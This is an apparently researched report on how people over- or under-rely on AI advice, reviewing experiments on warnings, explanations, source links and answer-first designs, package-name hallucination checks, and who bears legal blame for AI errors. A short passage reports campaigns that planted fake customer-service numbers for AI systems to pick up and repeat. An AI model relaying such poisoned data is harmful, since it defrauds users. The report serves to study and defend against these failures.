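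In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
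| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians acted on the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but their ratings did not predict how they treated patients.

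The physicians made the labels look true by following them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, physicians had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups, which were both 70%. In the second experiment, they had to compare treated with untreated patients, but on average they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

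Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the system, since they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them the system was experimental. But deference can explain their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing the outcomes. The experiment was also much simpler than medical practice.

The two sets of experiments are consistent if the kind of feedback matters more than the amount. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned from being told four times whether the adviser's answer was right. The physicians saw 60 outcomes but were never told whether the system was right, and had to infer it from noisy results that partly depended on their own choices. Similarly, a driver who reaches a missing bridge has fairly direct evidence that the map is wrong, while a doctor whose patient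 recovers may never know whether the AI's advice contributed.

Feedback can also change trust in one party but not another. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser whose advice they could not easily check. When the adviser made a mistake and an AI system visibly corrected it, people trusted the adviser less but did not trust the AI more.

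### Why rare mistakes teach so little

The unreliable adviser in Jones and colleagues' study was wrong every time, which made it easy to recognise. A source that errs 3% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, so a user who saw only four would rarely learn that it makes mistakes. Even 100 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. A user would need about 300 correct answers in a row to rule out a rate above 1%.

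These figures assume that the user learns of every mistake. A source that errs 3% of the time appears to err only 0.3% of the time if the user catches 10% of its mistakes. After 100 answers, the user has probably received about three wrong ones but has a 74% chance of having noticed none. A user who never checks sees no mistakes, however many the source makes.

Experience can therefore raise or lower trust without making it more accurate. For example, a user who happens to catch one mistake in the first ten answers may conclude that the source is wrong 10% of the time, and algorithm aversion could then lead them to abandon a source that is more reliable than they are.

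Learning which kinds of answers to trust takes even more evidence. A user has to notice several citation mistakes to discover that a chatbot is reliable about history but not about citations. At the rates above, 1,000 answers contain about 30 mistakes, and the user notices three of them. The developer may have replaced the model by the time a pattern emerges. But 1,000 such users would notice about 3,000 mistakes between them, so an organisation that collected their reports could detect patterns that no single user could.

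### The signals in a model's answers

Users may struggle to learn from experience how reliable a model is, and the way an answer reads can also mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in language models' answers with how often the answers were right. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

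The models' probabilities, which users normally don't see, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the users did. An interface could therefore give users some of the information they need.

Jones and colleagues found few dependable clues in their conversations. Their models used mathematics more often when arguing for true answers, but many of those arguments contained none. The models were also more likely to succeed when they flattered the participant in their first message, though only an experiment that varied the flattery could show whether it caused the success.

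A plain "I don't know" would be a clearer signal, but leading models differ greatly in how often they give one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

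Suppose that two models each know the answers to 80 questions out of 100. One guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives about 92 answers, of which 12 are wrong. The other guesses on 4% of the rest, so it gives about 81 answers, of which one is wrong. A user who accepts every answer adopts far fewer errors from the second model, because it withholds most of the wrong answers that the user would otherwise have to detect. However, a model could also lower its guessing rate by declining questions that it would have answered correctly, and the rate alone does not measure how many correct answers the user loses this way.

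Published test scores are another possible guide to a model's reliability, but Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. They assembled 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

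A user who tests a chatbot with one easy question and gets the right answer may trust it too much on the next one. People also tend to assume that anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve an easy one, but that assumption is unreliable for these models. Some of the failures did follow a pattern that users could learn. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so users have reason to trust such models less with pictures than with text.

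## What interface design the evidence supports

Few users will realize that a model is less reliable with pictures than with text, so designers have tried to build warnings, reasons and obstacles into the interface. A useful measure makes people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many right ones. When a system is reliable, even a small increase in rejected right answers can cancel the benefit. A system that is right 97% of the time gives about 32 right answers for every wrong one. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a measure that makes users reject an extra 32% of wrong answers has no net benefit if it also makes them reject an extra 1% of right ones.

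Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one often do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for their bank's login page, and the chatbot invents an address by adding a word to the bank's name. A fraudster has registered that domain and put a copy of the bank's page there. A customer who rejects a right address loses a few minutes finding it elsewhere, but one who accepts the fraudster's address may lose their savings. A safeguard that would be a nuisance for restaurant recommendations could be worthwhile for login addresses.

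A more accurate model does not solve the problem by itself. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a study in which Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 lay people medical scenarios and let some of them consult language models. The models alone identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual resources.

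Most experiments record whether people took the advice but not why. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues list, all examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. If an intervention makes fewer people follow wrong advice, researchers may not know whether people looked the answer up or just became less willing to change their minds. Designers need to know which, because a bank customer who never doubts the address needs a reason to check it, while one who checks it by opening the fraudster's convincing page needs a more reliable way to check.

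### General warnings

Companies add notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" to make users more skeptical of every answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that notice on 186 medical students. In each of three cases that fitted two diagnoses, students chose one diagnosis and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

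This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the students had no clear error to catch. Students in both groups also rarely took the advice, so there was little for the warning to reduce. The estimate was imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

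Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning on people who took more of the advice. They recruited 400 people online and paid a bonus for right answers. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be bad about as often as it was good, and could change their answers. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

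| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a warning | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more right advice, though chance could explain those increases. Only the warning significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62, and none of the three measures improved it for the jars. With implied answers, the share of people who completely ignored good advice about the jars rose from 9% to 33%, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves.

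The warning's success may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that for plain advice twelve times, counting each of the three definitions of reliance for the jars, and one p-value of 0.04 among twelve comparisons is not surprising. Even a real effect might fade, because participants saw the warning four times in one sitting, while a regular user may see it thousands of times and learn to ignore it. The word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to Skitka's students.

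People may also become more skeptical of a source without relying on it less. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which people learned to distrust AI as a source. They became more skeptical of AI in general, but specific AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. A general warning would leave the bank customer in a similar position, because the same warning appears beside both right and wrong addresses.

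### Explanations

An explanation can expose a mistake by giving the user something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer seem well supported. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a made-up AI system that was right half the time. The system's answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

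| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one. People probably agreed so often with bare wrong answers because the study used questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

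Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In its maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, which makes sense because tracing a proposed route is much quicker than finding one. Participants over-relied more when explanations were harder to understand and less when they could earn a bonus for right answers.

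Many explanations give the user nothing comparable to trace. The chatbot might tell the bank customer that the bank has moved its login page to a separate domain for security. That sounds reasonable, but the customer can test it only by finding the bank's real site, which is what they wanted the chatbot to do. Novices in a field can also have difficulty testing an explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.

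### Explanation formats in radiology

Experts may be able to use an explanation that would mislead a novice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

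| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures for the list refer to its top diagnosis, and the ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

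Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. In their figures, radiologists who saw the reasoning resisted wrong diagnoses better than those who saw the list, but only about as well as those who saw a single diagnosis. These figures also come from very few cases, because GPT-4 made between four and seven mistakes in each format.

Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it produced its reasoning step by step. This format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's accuracy, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

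The list of five possible diagnoses did worst, although doctors routinely compare several to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can seem complete, so a doctor is less likely to think of a sixth. A designer who adds alternatives to encourage doubt could therefore reduce it.

### Source links and visible contradictions

A link to a source lets a user check an answer with one click. In the experiment with Theta, sources without explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. This is evidence that sources help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is stronger than the evidence Kim and colleagues found for explanations.

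Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. Even people who opened a source usually got these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

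Links can also make an answer seem credible when nobody has checked them. Some participants wrote that sources made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 reported rejecting answers because they had no sources. Users might therefore trust a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages, even if nobody intended it to mislead them.

The best format depends on how reliable the system is. When Theta was right half the time, people were most accurate with sources alone (52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources and explanations together). If people responded the same way to a better system, they would be more accurate with both than with sources alone once the system was right more than 57% of the time, because they would accept more of its right answers.

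People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong answers. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference.

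For the bank customer, a useful source would be the financial regulator's register or the bank's main website, since either leads to the real login page. A link to the invented page would be useless because the fraudster controls what it displays. An attentive customer might notice if the chatbot gave one address in its text and another in the link, but a fraudster benefits most from an invented address that the model repeats consistently.

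### Stated uncertainty and highlighting

Showing a model's uncertainty could help users more than a general warning if the uncertainty differed between right and wrong answers. Bo and colleagues highlighted in red the pieces of text to which the model had assigned a probability below about 37%, and in pink those between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities describe the model's choice of words rather than its uncertainty about facts. A model might assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" but a high probability to a false number.

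Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, highlighting cut the share who followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points but raised the share who rejected right advice by 14. If the advice were right in 97% of such disagreements, highlighting would lead people to reject about 25 additional pieces of right advice for each additional piece of wrong advice.

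A confidence percentage is easier to read, but it may not track accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems in quiz tournaments. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Across the tournaments, when people and AI systems disagreed, stated confidence was little better than chance at indicating who was right.

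Showing users uncertainty seems more useful when it tracks accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's internal confidence tends to be higher when its answers are right.

The mistakes attackers most like to exploit may be the hardest to highlight. The fraudster's domain, like many invented package names, may be the model's most likely continuation, so highlighting based on word probabilities could miss it. The customer might then trust the domain because it isn't highlighted, much as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on an alarm that stayed silent.

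### Descriptions of where a system fails

A designer can also tell users which kinds of answer are often wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. One group worked alone, and another saw an AI system's answers. A third group saw the answers and also a note on each item from a category that the AI often got wrong, for instance that it confused two species 80% of the time. These notes appeared on 10 of each person's 30 items.

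For reviews and birds, people with the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. For satellite images, there was no significant difference. The notes clearly helped people catch errors in only one category, two species of woodpecker, where the AI's answers alone made people less accurate than working without AI, and the notes removed that harm. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results when they write that the notes improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains.

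The review task shows why a correct description may not be enough. People read in one note that the AI was right only 20% of the time on a certain type of review. Since a review was either genuine or fake, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Yet accuracy on those reviews did not improve significantly. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

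The notes did not seem to make people distrust the AI's other answers. If anything, people relied on the AI slightly more when an item had no note. But each group had only about 25 people per task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

A good note for the bank customer would name the weakness and offer an alternative: "This assistant often gets bank addresses wrong. Use the one printed on your card." The developer has to discover the weakness before writing the note, and update the note when the model changes. It is also unclear whether people scrutinise error-prone kinds of content more closely, because none of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared different kinds of content.

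### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who answers before seeing advice has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

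When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion chose that ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three slower designs. People found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate suggestion, 27% with the slower designs, and 49% without any AI. The slower designs therefore removed less than half of the harm from wrong suggestions.

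Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the slower designs. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. With a more reliable AI system, that loss could outweigh the gain from catching wrong suggestions. The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering before seeing the suggestion. The slower designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and they liked these designs less.

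In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly with 70 clinicians. Clinicians averaged 85% on written cases if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. Chance could explain the difference between the two orders, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The trial measured overall performance with no planted errors, so it can't show which order makes wrong advice easier to resist.

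Having clinicians enter their own diagnoses first also affected the AI's analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This agreement could reassure a clinician without providing much independent evidence. A designer could avoid this by withholding the user's answer from the model until it has produced its own.

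People can also become attached to their first answer. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournaments answered before they saw suggestions from two AI systems. They missed correct suggestions (3.9% of opportunities) more often than wrong ones misled them (1.7%). When one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams more willing to abandon wrong answers.

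The bank customer asked because they did not know the address, so they have no answer to give. If the interface made them guess, they might combine the bank's name with "login", as both the model and the fraudster did. The chatbot's answer would then match their guess and make them more confident in the wrong address.

### Checking that a name exists

A system can also check an answer before displaying it, which protects users who would never have doubted it. Before suggesting a software package, for example, it can look up the name in the package registry. *Slopsquatting*, a study of coding assistants by the security company TrendAI, found that agents able to search the web invented about half as many package names as models without such tools. An assistant connected to three live checking services invented the fewest.

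That comparison probably makes the agents look better than they are. TrendAI gave 100 tasks to the basic models, then manually tested the agents on the ten tasks where the basic models had invented the most names. A second attempt at those tasks could look better by chance alone, as may have happened with the hardest cases in the copilot trial.

More seriously, an existence check can't catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it. The check mainly blocks names whose installation would have failed anyway. In the earlier example, where attackers have registered one invented name in 100, blocking every unregistered name reduces the average cost of a mistake only from about $202 to $200.

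An early check can still stop a mistake from spreading. No package called react-codeshift existed when an AI-written skill file first included an instruction for agents to run it, so a check then would have caught the name before people copied the file. The system also has to consult the right registry, because an assistant may recommend a JavaScript package's name for use in Python, as in a case TrendAI describes.

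*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a tool that also uses a package's age, number of releases, author and description. It estimates the probability that a model invented the package's name, even if an attacker has since registered it. A company can then block the names that are most likely invented and send uncertain ones to a person for review. In a test on 1,734 pieces of code from six models, the extra information produced ten warnings that an existence check alone would not have produced.

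All ten warnings concerned the same two packages, to which the tool gave a probability of about 30%. Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate new projects. The test therefore shows that the tool can pick out obscure packages, but not that it can catch attacks. Reviewing such packages delays the use of legitimate new software, and an attacker can fill in a package's missing details and wait for it to age.

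Checking that a web address loads would have removed the 37% of addresses in Unit 42's test that led nowhere, but it would not catch a fraudster's copy of a bank's page, which loads normally. Checking the domain's age might expose the copy, since an established bank is unlikely to have moved its login page to a domain registered last week. But the fraudulent domain imitating a bank in the UAE was already 11 months old when Unit 42's models produced its address.

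### Verified records and abstention

To protect the bank customer, the system needs to establish that the login address belongs to the bank, which it can do by copying login addresses only from a record that the bank or its regulator maintains. The fraudster's domain is not in that record, so the customer never sees it, even if it exists. The same rule for phone numbers could have kept Fernando's number out of answers about pharmacies and bicycle shops.

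The system still has to choose the right entry, which is difficult when two banks have similar names. Someone also has to keep the record current and verify changes carefully, because an outdated or corrupted entry would give every customer the same wrong address. Many small businesses may have no entry. None of the interface experiments above tested this measure, so the case for it is based on how the attack works.

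When the system has no verified address, it can decline to give one. Suppose it withholds 100 of 1,000 addresses, and 20 of those 100 are wrong. Twenty customers avoid a wrong address, and the other 80 spend a few minutes looking up one the system could have supplied. This tradeoff is worthwhile for bank logins, but probably not for restaurant opening hours. The system should also suggest where to look, such as the back of the customer's bank card, because a customer who gets only a refusal may ask another chatbot and get a wrong address.

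### The measures compared

Support for the measures in the last three rows of the table comes mainly from how the mistakes and attacks work, because the experiments did not test users' reliance with those measures in place.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Moderate, with mixed results | Little or none in most tests | No clear change | Effect after months of use |
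| Explanation | Fairly strong | Usually rises; can fall if checking is easy | Often falls | Which explanations ordinary users can check |
| Source links | Moderate: one large experiment | Falls | May fall | Most people do not click; real sources may be worse |
| Visible contradictions | Weak: three questions | Seems to fall | Unknown | No planned comparison |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Moderate: one experiment, two tasks | Fell in one task | Seems to rise | Word probabilities may not reflect factual doubt |
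| Description of failures | Weak to moderate: small groups | Fell for one category of error | No sign of a rise | Someone must find the pattern and suggest an action |
| Answering first | Moderate, but mostly tested with other designs | Probably falls | May rise | Users who have no answer to give |
| Existence check | Strong logic, limited testing | Removes unregistered names only | Little effect | Passes names that attackers have registered |
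| Verified records | Reasoning only | Should fall sharply | Rises where records are missing | Coverage and upkeep |
| Abstention | Reasoning only | Should fall | Users lose some right answers | How many right answers the system withholds |

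## Who is blamed and who pays

None of these measures stops every wrong answer, so somebody has to bear the losses from the ones that get through. People often blame whoever was in a position to stop the harm rather than the person the error began with, such as the user who mistypes an address or the developer whose chatbot invents one. Courts tend to ask who should have checked.

### The moral crumple zone

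Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest person working with it, even if that person had little control over the system. The person can end up protecting the system, as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

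The operators' error came from their instruments, but within two weeks a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The plant's managers had ignored a pipe that kept clogging for weeks, and its designers had left out the gauge the operators needed, but these failures received less attention.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. The headlines show whom reporters blamed, but they can't show whether people would have blamed a machine less for the same mistake. The nearest human also doesn't always take the blame. After the three deaths in Bareilly, some news outlets blamed Google Maps in their headlines.

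### Drivers and automated cars

Awad and Levine (2020) tested this with imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a scale up to 100.

In some stories, the main driver was steering safely and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the standby driver far more than the main driver, whether the standby driver was a person or a machine. In others, both made a mistake, as the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. In the first experiment, 786 participants rated the human's blame in these stories about 17 points higher than the machine's.

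The gap arose because people blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian received a blame score of 68 when the standby driver was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake when the standby driver was a person. A user who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer is in much the same position as the human standby driver, so the user's presence may reduce the blame on the developer.

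The size of this effect is uncertain. In the other four experiments, the gap between human and machine ranged from 17 points to under 3, and the smallest gap came from the largest sample (2,000 people). Participants also read short stories, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Awad and Levine nevertheless worry that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their systems, and suggest that regulators may need to set the standards.

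### Jurors and radiologists

Doctors can face blame for disagreeing with an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with malpractice cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist responsible if an AI system had found the abnormality. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed it too.

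Blame does not always fall on whoever made the original error. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI has made their own error. One who misses a cancer because the AI did not flag it may have adopted the AI's error, but is still likely to take much of the blame.

The experiment also suggests that radiologists have a legal reason to agree with the AI, even when they doubt its answer. A jury normally hears about an ignored alert only when the alert was right, though the radiologist may have dismissed dozens of false ones that month. With software like the Epic Sepsis Model, dismissing any particular alert would usually be correct. Jurors can take this into account if they are told. According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report on the same experiment, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged radiologists less harshly when they learned the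 AI's error rates.

Blame also depends on how the radiologist works with the AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up experiment in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. When participants learned that the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. A hospital could therefore adopt two readings as a legal precaution, even if the second reading takes up the time the AI was supposed to save and catches few extra mistakes.

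Both experiments concern missed abnormalities. They don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed a false alert and gave a healthy patient a harmful treatment, so they can't establish that deferring to the AI is always the safer legal choice.

### Rulings on chatbots and invented citations

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline in February 2024.

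Blanchard and colleagues note that the correct policy was elsewhere on Air Canada's website, but the tribunal still held the airline liable. A customer who found both the chatbot's answer and the policy would have had no obvious way to tell which was right, whereas the airline had written the policy and could check the chatbot against it. The tribunal handles small claims, so its ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

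Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cited cases invented by an AI system. Blanchard and colleagues report that the courts treated these mistakes as failures of professional verification instead of excusable faults in a tool. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, and clients and judges rely on the lawyer to do so. The lawyer is also an intermediary, because a judge who trusts the filing could adopt the same invented case. The sanctions leave open whether a lawyer could recover any of the loss from the AI system's developer.

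American courts have begun to consider whether a chatbot can be a defective product. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed a wrongful-death claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) calls it a novel case about what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product. The claim concerned harmful conversations rather than false information, and the judge did not rule on whether the company was liable.

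### The Paxson family's lawsuit

Philip Paxson's family sued Google in North Carolina in September 2023 over his death after he drove off the collapsed bridge in Hickory. They also sued the land developers they consider responsible for the bridge. A Google spokesperson told Schoenbaum that the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. No judgment or settlement appears to have been reported since.

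McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a teaching note on business law, identifies the central issue as whether Google owed drivers a duty of care. Google could also argue contributory negligence, which in North Carolina generally defeats a claim if the victim's carelessness contributed even slightly to the accident. A jury that thought Paxson should have driven more slowly in the rain could award his family nothing, even if it thought Google was much more to blame. The defence generally does not apply to gross negligence, which the family also alleges.

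The family's strongest evidence is the resident's earlier report to Google, since acting on it would have cost far less than inspecting every private road. The local station WCNC also compared screenshots in which the rival app MapQuest showed a gap in the road and Google Maps did not. This suggests that a map company could find out about the gap, although it is unclear when MapQuest added it.

### Fake contact details

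In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers described campaigns that planted false customer-service numbers where AI systems would pick them up. The numbers were presented as those of 374 well-known brands, including airlines and banks. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), callers reached convincing call centres that charged far more than the official fees.

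Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected brands the researchers contacted said the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems.

These replies are not legal arguments about who should pay, despite the headline in Globes. A company can exclude a problem from its reward programme and still be liable for it, or fix it through another team. But after these replies, nobody had accepted the job of preventing the fraud. OpenAI's reason also points to a difficulty for victims, since a customer without a screenshot may be unable to prove what the chatbot's first answer was if it gives a different one the next day.

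### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make some of these claims easier. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and imposes liability without fault, so a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and the developer as the manufacturer. It also covers free services that a company supplies commercially, but exempts open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

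The directive does not treat information as a product, so a reader cannot use it to sue over a wrong dose in an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether it covers a chatbot that invents a dose. The victim could argue that the AI system is defective because it presents invented information as fact, and the developer could reply that the complaint is really about information. The directive is clearer about navigation, since it gives a continuous supply of traffic data as an example of a service that can count as part of a product.

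The type of loss also matters:

| Harm from an intermediary's mistake | Type of loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver dies on a route over a missing bridge | Death | Yes, if the product was defective |
| A recommended package destroys someone's family photos | Personal data | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The same package destroys a programmer's work files | Professional data | No |
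| A customer pays a fraudster who owns an invented number | Purely financial | No |
| Strangers keep calling a man whose number a chatbot gives out | Privacy and nuisance | Only if they cause a medically recognised injury |

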